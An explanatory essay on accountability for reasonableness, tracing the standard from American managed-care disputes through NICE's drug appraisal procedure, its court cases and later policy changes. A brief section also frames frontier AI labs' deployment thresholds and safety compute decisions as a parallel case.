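# Accountability for reasonableness as a standard for frontier AI labs' deployment and safety resource decisions

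## What is accountability for reasonableness, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Accountability for reasonableness (A4R) is a standard of fair procedure for organisations that must refuse people some of the things they need. Norman Daniels, a philosopher at Tufts University, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, developed it in the 1990s with American health insurers in mind. An insurer meets the standard if it publishes its decisions and the reasons for them, relies only on reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant, lets people challenge the outcome, and operates under some form of regulation that enforces these conditions. Public health bodies later took up the idea, including NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund.

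Daniels and Sabin made the philosophical case in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), an article whose subtitle includes "the legitimacy problem for insurers". Their book *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002) extended the argument to drug benefits, doctors' financial incentives and public contracts for mental health care.

### The quarrel over managed care

Managed care is health insurance in which the insurer also helps decide what treatment members receive. The insurer may restrict members to certain doctors, require its approval before an operation, or decline to pay for a new drug. American employers moved their staff into such plans in the 1980s as premiums rose, and by 1996 about 63 percent of Americans belonged to one, according to the Cato Institute's *Getting Beyond Managed Care Backlash*.

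People were less hostile to their own plan than to managed care in general. KFF's *Kaiser/Harvard National Survey of Americans' Views on Managed Care* (1997) found that most insured respondents gave their plan a B or higher, yet 59 percent of the public said managed care had made it harder for sick people to see specialists, while 25 percent said it had made it easier. Robert Blendon, a co-author of the survey, explained the gap in remarks reported in California Healthline's *Managed Care*. He said people were generally happy, but feared a refusal when they were very sick and wanted a timely appeals process for serious cases.

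Some refusals ended up in court. Hall and Anderson's *Health Insurers' Assessment of Medical Necessity* begins with the case of Tishna Rollo, an eight-year-old with a relapsed kidney cancer. Blue Cross/Blue Shield had declined to cover a bone marrow transplant with high-dose chemotherapy, her only realistic hope. The judge wrote that he had to decide whether she "could live or whether she must die". Judges and insurance executives both seem odd people to settle that question, and patients could fairly ask what gave a private company the right to decide it.

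Daniels describes how insurers usually made coverage decisions in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, a paper for a workshop on measuring health. A plan compared a new treatment only with the existing treatment for the same patients, and mostly covered it if it brought a net benefit. When a plan refused something because of its cost, the refusal implied that the money would do more good elsewhere, but the plan was unlikely to specify where. Many patients and clinicians therefore concluded that the insurer cared about its profits.

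### Why Daniels and Sabin gave up on principles

One remedy would be to agree on principles of fair rationing and hold every insurer to them. Several countries with universal health coverage tried something like this through national commissions. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, an editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, Daniels (2000) cites with approval an assessment that the resulting principles were too general and unclear to use. He thinks the problem is more fundamental than poor drafting. His workshop paper sets out a family of "unsolved rationing problems" on which thoughtful people persistently disagree.

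People disagree about how much priority the sickest patients should have. One extreme view is that they should have absolute priority, however little a treatment helps them, and the other is that money should go wherever it produces the most health, whoever gets it. When Daniels and others informally asked students and health professionals about such cases, very few held either extreme view. Most were in between, but they varied considerably in how much total benefit they would give up to help the worst off.

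A related problem is deciding when many small benefits should outweigh a few large ones. In 1990 Oregon's Health Services Commission used a cost-benefit calculation to rank treatments, and it placed tooth capping above appendectomy. An appendectomy cost about $4,000, many times the price of a cap, so the same money could cap many teeth, and their combined benefit exceeded that of one appendectomy. Critics found the ranking absurd, but it is much harder to state a rule that would have avoided it, because few people think benefits should never be added up.

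Another problem is the conflict between producing the best outcome and giving each person a fair chance. Suppose Alice and Betty will each die within a week without a heart transplant, but only one heart is available. Alice would live two years with it and Betty twenty. Giving the heart to Betty produces more life, but Alice can ask why she should give up her only chance because someone else would gain more. She wants a lottery. The philosopher Dan Brock proposed a weighted lottery, in which Alice might get a one-in-ten chance.

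Economists can answer all these questions with cost-effectiveness analysis, which ranks treatments by the health they yield per dollar. Health is often counted in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs (one QALY is a year of life in full health, or its equivalent in longer life at lower quality). Used mechanically, the analysis gives the sickest no priority, allows any adding up that raises the total, and always favours Betty. Daniels objects that these are themselves contested moral answers, which assume that a gain to one person always makes up for a loss to another. He would use the analysis as one input to a decision but not let it settle the decision.

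He says that these problems are unsolved and that no publicly acceptable solution is in prospect, though he allows that philosophers may yet solve them. But an insurer has to decide this year whether to cover a drug. Daniels and Sabin therefore looked for agreement on how to decide. People who would weigh Alice's claim differently may still accept the same procedure for settling it, much as opponents in a lawsuit can accept the same rules of evidence.

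### The four conditions and one refused drug

The procedure that Daniels sets out for managed care has four conditions:

1. Publicity: decisions and the reasons for them must be publicly accessible.
2. Relevance: the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people can agree are relevant in the context. For a health plan, this means relevant to meeting its members' diverse needs with limited resources.
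3. Appeals: there must be a way to challenge decisions and to revise them in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the organisation meets the other conditions.

Daniels mentions clopidogrel, a blood thinner that makes a good test case. At the time, it was much more expensive than aspirin and about 8 percent more effective at preventing heart attacks in high-risk patients. A health plan could refuse to cover it and tell its high-risk members to take aspirin instead.

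A letter that reads "not a covered benefit" would breach the publicity condition, and so would a public list of covered drugs with no explanation. The plan would have to publish its reasoning, for example that it accepts the 8 percent figure but judges the extra protection too small for the extra cost. The explanation must also reach everyone the policy affects, including members who have not yet had heart trouble. Daniels gives the moral reason in the *BMJ*: "There must be no secrets where justice is involved". Publishing reasons is also useful in practice because they accumulate like case law. If the plan later covers another drug that does less good for more money, its members can point to the clopidogrel decision and demand an explanation.

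The relevance condition limits what the published reasons may be. "The same money would do more for other members" might meet it. A heart patient may think that the plan has struck the balance wrongly and still accept that other members' needs bear on the question. "Our managers earn a bonus when drug spending falls" fails, because it has nothing to do with why people joined the plan. Daniels noticed a harder case among real insurers, where a plan cites cost but does not say whether the savings will pay for other treatment or go to some non-medical use. That reason is incomplete, because members cannot tell whether they are making a sacrifice for other patients or for the shareholders.

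Daniels later reworded this condition to require that the organisation give a reasonable explanation of how it seeks "value for money" in meeting health needs (quoted in Badano, 2018, *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*). Badano, a critic of the standard, objects that a very wide variety of considerations has some bearing on value for money. Both wordings exclude bad kinds of reason but do not rank the good ones. Two plans could look at the same evidence on clopidogrel, reach opposite decisions and both satisfy the condition.

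Suppose one of the high-risk members cannot take aspirin because it makes her stomach bleed. The comparison behind the refusal does not fit her, and the appeals condition requires that she be able to say so to someone with the power to change the decision. A complaints line whose staff can only repeat the policy would not meet this condition. The condition also covers challenges to the policy itself, for instance after a new trial shows a larger benefit. In the *BMJ* editorial, Daniels discusses two committees, one for cardiac care and one for cancer, that decided on new technologies and had improved their decisions by revising them. He still wanted the people affected to have a way to appeal, since otherwise only the committee can decide when to reconsider.

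The enforcement condition is meant to stop a health plan from adopting all of this as company policy and then dropping it when the first very expensive drug arrives. A state regulator could enforce the policy, or an accrediting body that the insurers had agreed to obey, since Daniels's wording allows voluntary regulation. A plan would breach the condition if it alone judged whether it had kept its promises.

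### Who counts as fair-minded, and where the idea comes from

The relevance condition depends on fair-minded people, whom Kapiriri and Martin (2006), in *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, define as people who seek to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. They need not be neutral or expert. A heart patient who badly wants clopidogrel can be fair-minded, provided that she argues from considerations that other members could also accept. A patient who rejects every reason that would deny him his drug is not fair-minded, and neither is an insurer that listens only to arguments about profit. So the test is not a vote among those present, and an organisation cannot fail it merely because somebody objects. Someone must still judge which objectors are being unreasonable.

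This figure comes from John Rawls, the American political philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is about what terms of cooperation free and equal people could justify to one another. Daniels had already extended Rawls's theory to medicine. He argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care* explains, that illness narrows the range of lives a person can reasonably choose, so a society with a duty to protect fair opportunity must also protect health. That principle supports universal access to a reasonable array of services, but it doesn't settle whether to buy clopidogrel, because people who agree on protecting opportunity still disagree about how much priority to give the sickest patients and how to add up benefits. A4R is a way to make the decisions that the principle leaves open.

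Accountability for reasonableness also grew out of a dispute about why a majority vote should bind the people who lose it. On what the political theorist Joshua Cohen called the aggregative view, voting is legitimate because it counts everyone's interests equally. Daniels thinks this works for matters of taste. If a group can buy only one flavour of ice cream, the pleasure of those who wanted chocolate offsets the frustration of those who wanted vanilla. Moral convictions are different from tastes, because telling someone who thinks a policy is wrong that most people like it doesn't answer her objection.

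Deliberative democrats therefore require people to justify their votes with reasons that everyone can recognise as relevant, which rules out appeals to religious faith, for example. The minority still loses the vote, but the decision rests on reasons it accepts as relevant, even if it would have weighed them differently.

Daniels used the same argument against a rival proposal in health care. Erik Nord, a Norwegian researcher, wanted to ask the public how many outcomes of one kind were worth as much as a given number of another, and to build the answers into the measures that planners use. Daniels welcomed the surveys as information but doubted that they could replace deliberation, partly because a survey may pick up mere tastes. Nord's own evidence also showed that answers varied with political party, and averaging them would hide that disagreement without settling it.

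The four conditions do not make a private insurer democratic, since the plan's members still do not vote on its decisions about clopidogrel. Daniels hoped that published reasons and real appeals would bring the insurer's decisions into a wider public debate about limits, where democratic institutions could take them up.

### Legitimacy and justice

A patient whose insurer refuses coverage may object that the insurer had no right to decide, or that it decided wrongly. These objections are easy to confuse, but the first concerns legitimacy, the moral authority to make a decision that binds or affects others, including those who disagree with it, and the second concerns justice. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on the ethics of digital health, illustrates the difference with a criminal trial. One can accept a verdict of "not guilty" as legitimate because the trial was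 fair, while believing that the defendant committed the crime.

Insurers at first refused to pay for bone marrow and stem cell transplants for breast cancer. Taylor reports in *Are we at medical limits and not admitting it?* that later evidence showed the transplants to be wholly ineffective for women whose cancer had spread. The refusals turned out to be medically sound, but a woman who had received neither an explanation nor a hearing would still have had reason to object.

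Daniels holds that legitimacy depends partly on how an organisation sets limits, as well as on who sets them. He also makes the bolder claim that a fair process can make the outcome just. *Expanded HTA* (Daniels, Porteny and Urritia, 2016) compares this to a coin toss to decide who starts a game. Nobody has a prior claim to go first, so it is fair for whoever wins the toss to do so. Rawls called this pure procedural justice. Daniels and his co-authors argue that people who share no principle for dividing a health budget may likewise treat the result of a fair process as fair.

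The comparison with a fair coin toss is imperfect, as Daniels and his co-authors acknowledge. No argument could show that a fair toss gave the wrong result, but a philosopher might one day persuade everyone of a principle for ranking patients. That principle would then "defeat" the procedure, and people could call an earlier result unfair. Daniels and his co-authors hold that the result stands until someone finds such a principle. Some moral limits apply from the start, however. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update in the *BMJ*, say that decisions must not be discriminatory, so even an excellent appeals process could not justify a plan's refusal to cover clopidogrel for women when it covers the drug for men.

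Many people, including Brock, accept the claim about legitimacy but reject the one about justice. The legitimacy claim is weaker and safer, and it is enough to make the standard worth having, because patients in the 1990s were largely disputing the insurers' right to decide. Whether following the procedure also leads to better decisions is a separate, empirical question. Daniels and colleagues report that when a group of Chinese health ministers asked Daniels whether A4R "works", he could not give an answer based on evidence.

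### Two decisions at AI companies

Like insurers, frontier AI labs are private organisations whose decisions about limits affect people who had no say in them. These labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A framework may contain deployment thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the policy calls for the lab to strengthen safeguards, delay releasing the model or not release it. The lab has to choose these levels and judge whether a new model has reached them. It also has to decide how much of its computing power to use as safety compute, which is the share for safety research, testing models or running safeguards. The same chips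 could instead train the next model or serve paying customers.

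## How does NICE turn the four conditions into a procedure?

NICE adopted accountability for reasonableness by name. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* (Charlton 2021) quotes NICE's 2008 statement that the procedural principles it had drawn from the standard "give legitimacy to NICE guidance". The British government set up NICE in 1999, and it now evaluates around 70 medicines a year and recommends 91 percent of them (NICE 2025). Most go through a technology appraisal, which follows rules in a 193-page manual (NICE 2022, last updated March 2026).

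### From the scope to an estimate

If NICE were appraising a drug for a fatal lung disease, it would start by writing a scope that defines which patients to consider and which existing treatments to compare the drug with. It would consult companies, patient groups and clinicians on a draft. The choice of comparison matters a lot, because the drug's extra cost would look larger against a cheap old treatment than against an expensive recent one.

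The company then has 56 days to submit its evidence, which normally includes trial results and an economic model. The model, often a spreadsheet, projects what happens to patients and what their care costs, with and without the drug. Patient groups and professional bodies can also submit evidence. NICE passes the company's submission to an external assessment group, a team of independent academics who look for weak assumptions and may rerun the model with different ones. The company may correct factual errors in the group's report.

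The model estimates health in QALYs. Each year of life counts for as much as its quality, on a scale where 1 is full health, and the scores come from surveys in which members of the public judge how good or bad various states of health would be. Suppose patients on the existing treatment live three years at a quality of 0.5, which makes 1.5 QALYs. With the new drug they live five years at 0.6, which makes 3. The gain is 1.5 QALYs per patient. (A real model would also discount later years, so that they count for slightly less.)

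If the drug adds £60,000 to the cost of each patient's care, its incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs:

£60,000 ÷ 1.5 = £40,000 per QALY

Charlton (2019), in *NICE and Fair?*, describes how NICE has separated assessment from appraisal since its early days. Assessment involves collecting evidence and estimating the ICER, without deciding whether the NHS should pay. In appraisal, a separate committee weighs that estimate against other considerations and makes a recommendation. The separation helps anyone who wants to object, because a patient group can say whether it disputes an estimate (patients on the drug live longer than the model predicts) or a judgement (two more years matter more at the end of a life).

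The two stages are not fully separate, because NICE has to decide in advance what the estimate may include, and some of those decisions are moral ones. In 1999 a company could ask NICE to count the gains from its drug getting people back to work. Charlton found that NICE had excluded such gains by 2013. NICE has therefore already made that decision when a committee receives the ICER.

### What else the money could buy

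Whether £40,000 per QALY is good value depends on what the NHS would otherwise do with the money. Its budget is fixed, so if it buys the lung drug, it must do less of something else. The health that other patients lose as a result is the drug's opportunity cost.

Suppose the NHS can buy a QALY elsewhere for £30,000. The £60,000 spent on one lung patient would have bought two QALYs for other people. The lung patient gains 1.5, so the population loses half a QALY for each patient treated. With 1,000 patients, the NHS would spend £60 million to gain 1,500 QALYs and give up 2,000.

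NICE defines net health benefit as the health gained minus the health given up, here −0.5 QALYs per patient. It concedes that it lacks complete information on what every competing NHS service costs and achieves, so it cannot determine the exact break-even price and uses a range instead. The standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY until April 2026, when ministers had NICE raise it to between £25,000 and £35,000.

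If a drug's ICER is below £25,000 per QALY, a committee will normally recommend it, and a committee that refuses must say what it found implausible or too uncertain in the estimate. Above £25,000, the committee must consider how certain the ICER is, whether the drug has benefits not captured by the QALY, and how it affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case on those grounds must be stronger the higher the ICER is. A committee could still recommend the lung drug at £40,000 if it had good reasons.

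### Severe and very rare conditions

The severity of the disease is probably the drug's best chance. NICE lets committees give extra weight to QALYs gained by people who would otherwise lose a great deal of health, and measures that loss in two ways. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs that patients on current treatment lose compared with other people of the same age and sex. The proportional shortfall is that number as a fraction of the QALYs those other people can expect. NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 if the absolute shortfall is at least 12 or the proportional shortfall is at least 0.85, and by 1.7 if the absolute shortfall is at least 18 or the proportional shortfall is at least 0.95. If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies.

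Lung patients on the existing treatment get 1.5 QALYs. If they are elderly, and others of their age could expect 12, their absolute shortfall is 10.5, too low to count, but their proportional shortfall is 10.5 ÷ 12, or 0.875. That earns a weight of 1.2. If the disease strikes younger people who could have expected 20 QALYs, the absolute shortfall is 18.5 and the weight is 1.7. NICE asks for the net health benefit at both ends of the range, with and without the weight, so the committee would see figures like these:

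| Severity weight | Weighted QALYs gained | Cost per weighted QALY | Net health benefit at £25,000 | Net health benefit at £35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | £40,000 | −0.90 | −0.21 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | £33,333 | −0.60 | +0.09 |
| 1.7 | 2.55 | £23,529 | +0.15 | +0.84 |

At the same price, the drug looks like poor value for the average patient, arguable value for the elderly group and good value for the younger group. The weight does not create any health, so other patients lose the same amount in each row. NICE makes them bear that loss because it sees a moral reason to value the gains of the severely ill more highly.

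Drugs for very rare diseases go through a separate programme for highly specialised technologies, where the usual limit is £100,000 per QALY. A drug that gives each patient more than 10 extra QALYs over a lifetime gets a weight that rises to 3 at 30 QALYs, so the effective limit can reach £300,000. NICE adds no further weight for severity because it considers severity when it selects drugs for the programme.

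With these weights, NICE answers one of the problems Daniels called unsolved, which is how much priority the sickest should have. A fair-minded person could defend 1.5 or 3 instead of 1.7. The weights also make no difference in his transplant example, because Alice and Betty are equally close to death and would both get the top weight. Betty would still have priority because she stands to gain more years.

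### The committee decides

The committee usually meets online, and the public and press can watch. Clinicians and people with experience of the disease help to interpret the evidence, and the company answers questions. Everyone then leaves except the committee and NICE's staff, who may stay but take no part in the decision. The members agree on a recommendation, normally by consensus.

Besides approving or rejecting a drug, the committee can recommend it for some patients only, or for use in research. If the drug might be good value but the evidence is too uncertain, the committee can recommend managed access, under which the NHS pays for the drug from a dedicated fund for up to five years while doctors collect the missing data. If the committee then rejects the drug, patients who have not started treatment lose access.

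Suppose the patients are elderly and the committee provisionally says no. NICE publishes the draft guidance and gives stakeholders 28 days to comment (it normally skips this step when the draft gives the company what it asked for). Patient groups might argue that the model undervalues relief from breathlessness. The company might offer a discount instead. With no severity weight, the extra cost would have to fall from £60,000 to £52,500 to reach £35,000 per QALY, or to £37,500 to reach £25,000 per QALY.

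The committee considers the comments and settles the final draft. Organisations that took part then have 15 working days to appeal. NICE publishes final guidance once it has dealt with any appeals. If the guidance is favourable, the NHS must normally fund the drug within three months.

### Public reasons and secret prices

When NICE refuses a patient a drug, it gives far more explanation than the American insurers' "not a covered benefit" letter. It publishes the committee's papers, the minutes, the comments it received and its replies. The guidance must explain how the committee interpreted the evidence and where its members were unsure, and NICE also publishes a version for lay readers.

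The main gap concerns prices, because companies often give the NHS a confidential discount that a published ICER could reveal. Suppose a discount reduces the lung drug's extra cost to £48,000. If NICE published both the gain of 1.5 QALYs and the new ICER of £32,000, anyone could multiply the two and work out the £12,000 discount. NICE therefore publishes the QALY gain but may withhold the ICER and state only whether it is above or below the level at which the drug might be good value.

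An outsider can then learn the committee's reason but cannot check the calculation behind it. Daniels argued for publishing reasons partly so that people could use past decisions as precedents. Secrecy makes this harder, because a patient group cannot show that NICE accepted a worse ratio last year if it never saw that ratio. In NICE's defence, the NHS may be unable to afford a drug without a secret discount. The company has the final say on releasing its confidential information, but it must defend the secrecy publicly and with evidence if someone challenges it.

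### Why NICE added a principle

The relevance condition does not rank the reasons it admits, so NICE paired A4R with a substantive principle it called an ethics of opportunity costs. Under this principle, committees should judge a treatment mainly by comparing the health it yields with the health the same money would yield elsewhere. They may depart from this when other values are important enough to justify the loss of health. Charlton says the principle specifies what "relevance" means for NICE.

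Procedure and principle each make up for a weakness in the other. Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy*, point out that a fair procedure can still produce an unjust decision, while a principle on its own is open to attack from anyone who thinks it is the wrong one. When NICE combines them, a lung patient who rejects cost-effectiveness can at least see how NICE applied it and argue for an exception, and one who accepts it can hold the committee to it.

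The principle also protects people who are absent from the discussion. The company, the lung charity and the lung specialists all have reason to take part in the appraisal. But nobody, including the patients themselves, knows which patients would lose out if the NHS bought the drug, and the threshold is almost the only part of the appraisal that protects their interests. Daniels found cost an incomplete reason when insurers cited it. The threshold completes it, since NICE can at least say that the savings stay in a fixed budget for other patients' care.

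NICE wanted some guidance from the public on the exceptions. It acknowledged that it had "no particular legitimacy to determine the social values" of NHS users, and in 2002 it set up a Citizens Council, a representative sample of the public that it consulted on specific moral questions. With the Council's help it drew up *Social value judgements*, a statement of 13 principles that its board issued in 2005. Under that edition, committees could depart from the principles for valid reasons. In the second edition, in 2008, NICE told them that all guidance should be in line with the principles, although the wording still left plenty of room for interpretation.

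The Council was a sensible way to find out which reasons ordinary people would accept, but its members represented a cross-section of the public and were not necessarily fair-minded in Daniels and Sabin's sense. According to Charlton, it last met in 2015. In 2020, NICE replaced the 2008 document with a shorter set of principles. The current manual refers committees to those principles and to the work of the NICE Listens programme.

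### What an appeal can change

NICE's *Guide to the technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeal process* (2023) lists who may appeal. The list includes the company, national patient groups, professional bodies, the experts who took part and several parts of government and the NHS, but not individual patients. The woman in the clopidogrel example who could not take aspirin would have to persuade a national heart charity to appeal for her. It would be better if the charity raised her case during the consultation, when the committee could still recommend the drug for patients like her.

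Under the rules in NICE's *Making an appeal*, an organisation may appeal on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that the recommendation is unreasonable in the light of the evidence. The first ground covers only the fairness of the process, so an appellant can't use it to argue that refusing lung patients the drug is unfair to them. To succeed on the third, an appellant must show that the guidance is "obviously and unarguably wrong", is illogical or does not add up.

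One of NICE's non-executive directors first screens out points that fall outside these grounds. The rest go to a panel of five, four of them independent of NICE, according to NICE's *Who considers the appeal?* The panel includes someone from the health service, someone from the life sciences industry and a lay member, and nobody who worked on the disputed guidance can sit on it. The panel cannot approve the drug itself. If it upholds a point, it can request minor changes to the guidance or send it back to the committee, which may reach the same conclusion with a better explanation.

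Janssen's challenge to NICE's refusal of Spravato, a nasal spray for depression, is a fair example of what an appeal achieves. Citeline's *Janssen Secures Only Partial Win In Appeal Against English Funding Snub* reports that the company raised nine points and won on one. The panel found that NICE had acted unfairly by not fully explaining how the committee took account of uncertainties in the evidence. In effect, the appeal enforced the publicity condition and left the committee to reconsider the drug.

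The appeals condition also covers new evidence, which the panel will not consider. NICE handles it separately by reviewing published guidance and updating it if the evidence, the costs or the usual treatment have changed. Together, the consultation, the appeal and the later review come fairly close to meeting the condition, though the review may seem slow to someone who has new trial results and a dying relative.

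### The law behind the procedure

The law requires the NHS to fund the drugs NICE recommends and NICE to follow its own procedure. Only the second duty corresponds to the enforcement condition, because Daniels and Sabin had enforcement of the procedure in mind. The right of appeal, for instance, is in the regulations that govern NICE, so NICE could not abolish it. Anyone who loses an appeal can also ask the High Court for a judicial review within three months of the decision.

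The courts have used this power to require NICE to disclose more. In the mid-2000s NICE restricted a class of Alzheimer's drugs to patients with moderately severe disease, although it had earlier recommended them for mild cases too, according to Casemine's *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health*. Eisai, which sold one of the drugs, wanted to test the economic model behind the change, but NICE gave it a read-only copy.

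With a read-only copy, Eisai could look at the model but could not change an assumption to see how the result changed. In the lung drug example, the ICER of £40,000 depends on a quality score of 0.6 for patients who take the drug. At 0.7, they would gain 2 QALYs instead of 1.5, and the ICER would fall to £30,000. That calculation is easy to do by hand, but a real model has many inputs that affect one another, and a company that cannot run it has no good way to find out which of them determined the result.

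At first instance, Eisai lost its argument that the consultation had been unfair, though it won on the separate ground that NICE had failed to comply with anti-discrimination law. The Court of Appeal reversed the fairness ruling in 2008. According to Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, it held that fairness required full disclosure of the model, so that a consultee could try to undermine it, and that administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh this requirement. The House of Lords refused to hear NICE's appeal, and NICE accepted that it must release working models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

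The judgment made a fairly abstract demand for public reasons usable for companies, but it helps the wider public less. Under the current manual, NICE sends the working model only to stakeholders who ask in writing and agree to keep it confidential. They may run the model only to test its reliability, and must delete it once the final guidance is published.

In *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2010), the Court of Appeal told NICE to reconsider its decision on Servier's drug strontium ranelate. NICE had discounted results from a subgroup that the researchers had picked out after the trial, and the court found that NICE had not adequately explained why that subgroup was inappropriate. The court left NICE to decide whether the drug was worth its price.

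## What happened when health bodies tried to follow it?

NICE has rewritten its procedure many times since 1999. Charlton examined whether the changes made the procedure fairer. She analysed 32 policy documents from 1999 to 2018, including every edition of the technical manuals, and held eight interviews with people who knew the appraisals well, including a committee chair, a board member and an industry representative. She judged the changes by the two standards NICE had chosen for itself, A4R and the ethics of opportunity costs, and concluded that NICE had moved away from both.

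### Rules in place of judgement

NICE's first manual had eight pages of substance, and by 2018 its successors had 139. One interviewee said detailed instructions had led companies to send in better and more uniform submissions, which made drugs easier to compare. Charlton worries more about the committee stage, where NICE had introduced four fixed rules on matters that committees used to decide case by case.

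The oldest rule is the cost-effectiveness threshold. Until 2004, committees decided for themselves whether a drug was worth its cost and what might justify an exception. The 2004 manual introduced a standard range and listed the factors a committee should cite when accepting a drug that cost more than £20,000 per QALY.

In 2008 NICE rejected several drugs for late-stage cancer, and patients and politicians protested. The next year it raised the limit to about £50,000 per QALY for drugs that extended life by at least three months in people who normally had less than two years to live. The same limit applied whether a drug added three months or five years. NICE gave no basis for these cut-offs, and several interviewees believed that the £50,000 figure came from the political need to approve one particular cancer drug. NICE has since replaced the rule with its severity weights, but the top weight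 of 1.7 gives nearly the same figure, £51,000, when applied to the old limit of £30,000.

Something similar happened with the discounting of future health. In 2010 a committee provisionally rejected a drug for osteosarcoma, a rare childhood bone cancer. NICE discounted health at 3.5 percent a year, so a year of life 30 years after a child was cured counted as 0.36 of a year. After another protest, NICE allowed a rate of 1.5 percent in special circumstances, which raises that figure to 0.64. It asked its Citizens Council about the policy several months later. The Council gave qualified support but did not want to draw up a definitive list of the relevant factors.

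For very rare diseases, NICE originally let its committee weigh value for money against other considerations. In 2017 it replaced that judgement with the fixed limit and weights it still uses, although its 2008 principles told committees to evaluate drugs for rare conditions like any other treatment.

Committees can in theory depart from these rules, but a company that met the criteria and was still refused would have good grounds to appeal. One interviewee called appraisal a "rubber stamping exercise". Charlton argues that the relevance condition is weakened because nobody had publicly defended the criteria, and the publicity condition because moral judgements look like technical ones. The decision to ignore a drug's effect on patients' ability to work, for example, was 45 pages into a 95-page manual.

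Rules are defensible because they are predictable and treat similar patients alike, and because a committee's unguided judgement can be even harder to explain in writing, as Charlton acknowledges. A rule could satisfy A4R if it were published with its justification, but NICE mostly published its rules without one.

### Weaker evidence

Charlton also found that NICE had come to accept weaker evidence. Early manuals strongly preferred randomised trials that compared two treatments directly. Later ones gave much more space to observational studies and indirect comparisons. They also let committees pick out patient subgroups during deliberations, which early manuals had discouraged because a large enough search will find some subgroup that did well by chance.

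Cancer drugs got the most generous treatment. From 2016 a drug needed only "the prospect of" a three-month gain to qualify for the higher limit. A drug that was still too uncertain could get temporary funding if it had "plausible potential" to be cost-effective. To refuse a cancer drug outright, a committee more or less had to show that the drug could not work well enough. A faster process introduced in 2006 had also made companies mainly responsible for collecting the evidence. Independent academics, who used to review the literature themselves, now mostly checked the company's evidence.

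The interviewees consistently believed that NICE was recommending drugs it would have rejected 15 years earlier. There were only eight of them, though they were well placed, and a single researcher coded the documents. Charlton studied NICE's policies and did not measure the results of its decisions, so she leaves the question of whether patients as a whole lost health to other research.

### More about procedure, less about reasons

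In her 2021 study, Charlton compared NICE's 2008 principles with the document that replaced them in 2020. She sorted the text into procedure (how NICE decides), substance (on what grounds) and background. Procedure rose from 15 percent of the 2008 document to 45 percent of the new one, while substance fell from 50 percent to 32 percent. Word counts measure emphasis but cannot prove that NICE hid anything, so she also checked whether the document disclosed the four fixed rules.

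The document left out two of them, the rule for dying patients and the lower discount rate. It said only that "a different threshold" applied to very rare diseases, without giving the figure or a reason. It gave £20,000 as the level below which NICE generally considers a treatment cost-effective but omitted the £30,000 upper limit, which better predicts NICE's decisions.

Committees were often more candid in individual decisions. In 2018 one recommended pertuzumab, a breast cancer drug, under the rule for dying patients, although these patients typically lived longer than the rule's 24-month limit. The committee explained that temporary funding had already made the drug standard care and that it was treating the case as special. A year earlier, another committee had rejected a weight-loss drug with an ICER of £23,750, inside the normal range, because the estimate was uncertain and the number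 of potential patients was huge. A fair-minded person could accept either explanation, but someone who had read only the 2020 principles would have expected the weight-loss drug to have the better chance.

### The trade deal

A much larger change came from outside NICE on 1 December 2025, when the British government announced that it would raise the threshold range by £5,000 under a deal with the United States on drug prices and tariffs. It was the first increase in 20 years, according to *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation.

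Four months later, the Office of the United States Trade Representative released the full text, *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026). It exempts British medicines from new American tariffs until January 2029, provided that the major British drug companies sign pricing and tariff agreements with Washington. In return, Britain will pay 25 percent more for new medicines and double its spending on them, from 0.3 percent of GDP in 2026 to 0.6 percent by 2036. The text lists the higher threshold as one way to do this. Britain may not recover the money through bigger rebates or tighter restrictions on access, and ministers from both countries will review progress every year.

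The government could not order NICE to comply. The Department of Health and Social Care's consultation document, *Changes to NICE regulations*, explains that ministers had no power to direct NICE's procedures and that NICE had to consult on any change to its approach. The government proposed letting ministers set the threshold and ending NICE's duty to consult on changes that followed from their direction. It opened the consultation on 9 December 2025, eight days after announcing the new range, and did not ask whether the range was right.

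According to the Department of Health and Social Care's response to the consultation, *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), 155 of the 203 replies (76 percent) opposed ending the duty to consult and 29 supported it. Organisations opposed the change by 60 to 8, and businesses were the largest group among them, so the objection did not come only from critics of the drug industry. Businesses mostly supported the ministerial power itself, and 89 percent of them wanted it to cover all NICE guidance that involves spending.

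People chose whether to reply, so the 76 percent is weak evidence of public opinion, and under A4R a majority would not settle the matter anyway. The reasons respondents gave matter more, and fair-minded people could hardly call them irrelevant. Respondents argued that consultation supports public trust and democratic accountability, and that outsiders might notice ways the threshold interacts with NICE's other methods.

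The government replied that the threshold reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments, which is a question for elected ministers. NICE could not meaningfully consult on a number it had no power to change, but it could still consult on how to implement it and would keep control of its other methods. In NICE's statement on the deal, its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, agreed that "it is right that government decides on the level of health spend".

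This argument is serious because NICE itself had disclaimed any special legitimacy to choose social values, and voters can remove ministers. But ministers could set the drugs budget without setting the threshold. If the threshold is supposed to estimate what other patients lose when the NHS buys a drug, its level is partly a question of fact, and winning an election does not give anyone the authority to decide facts. Even where ministers have the right to decide, A4R would require them to publish their reasons and hear challenges.

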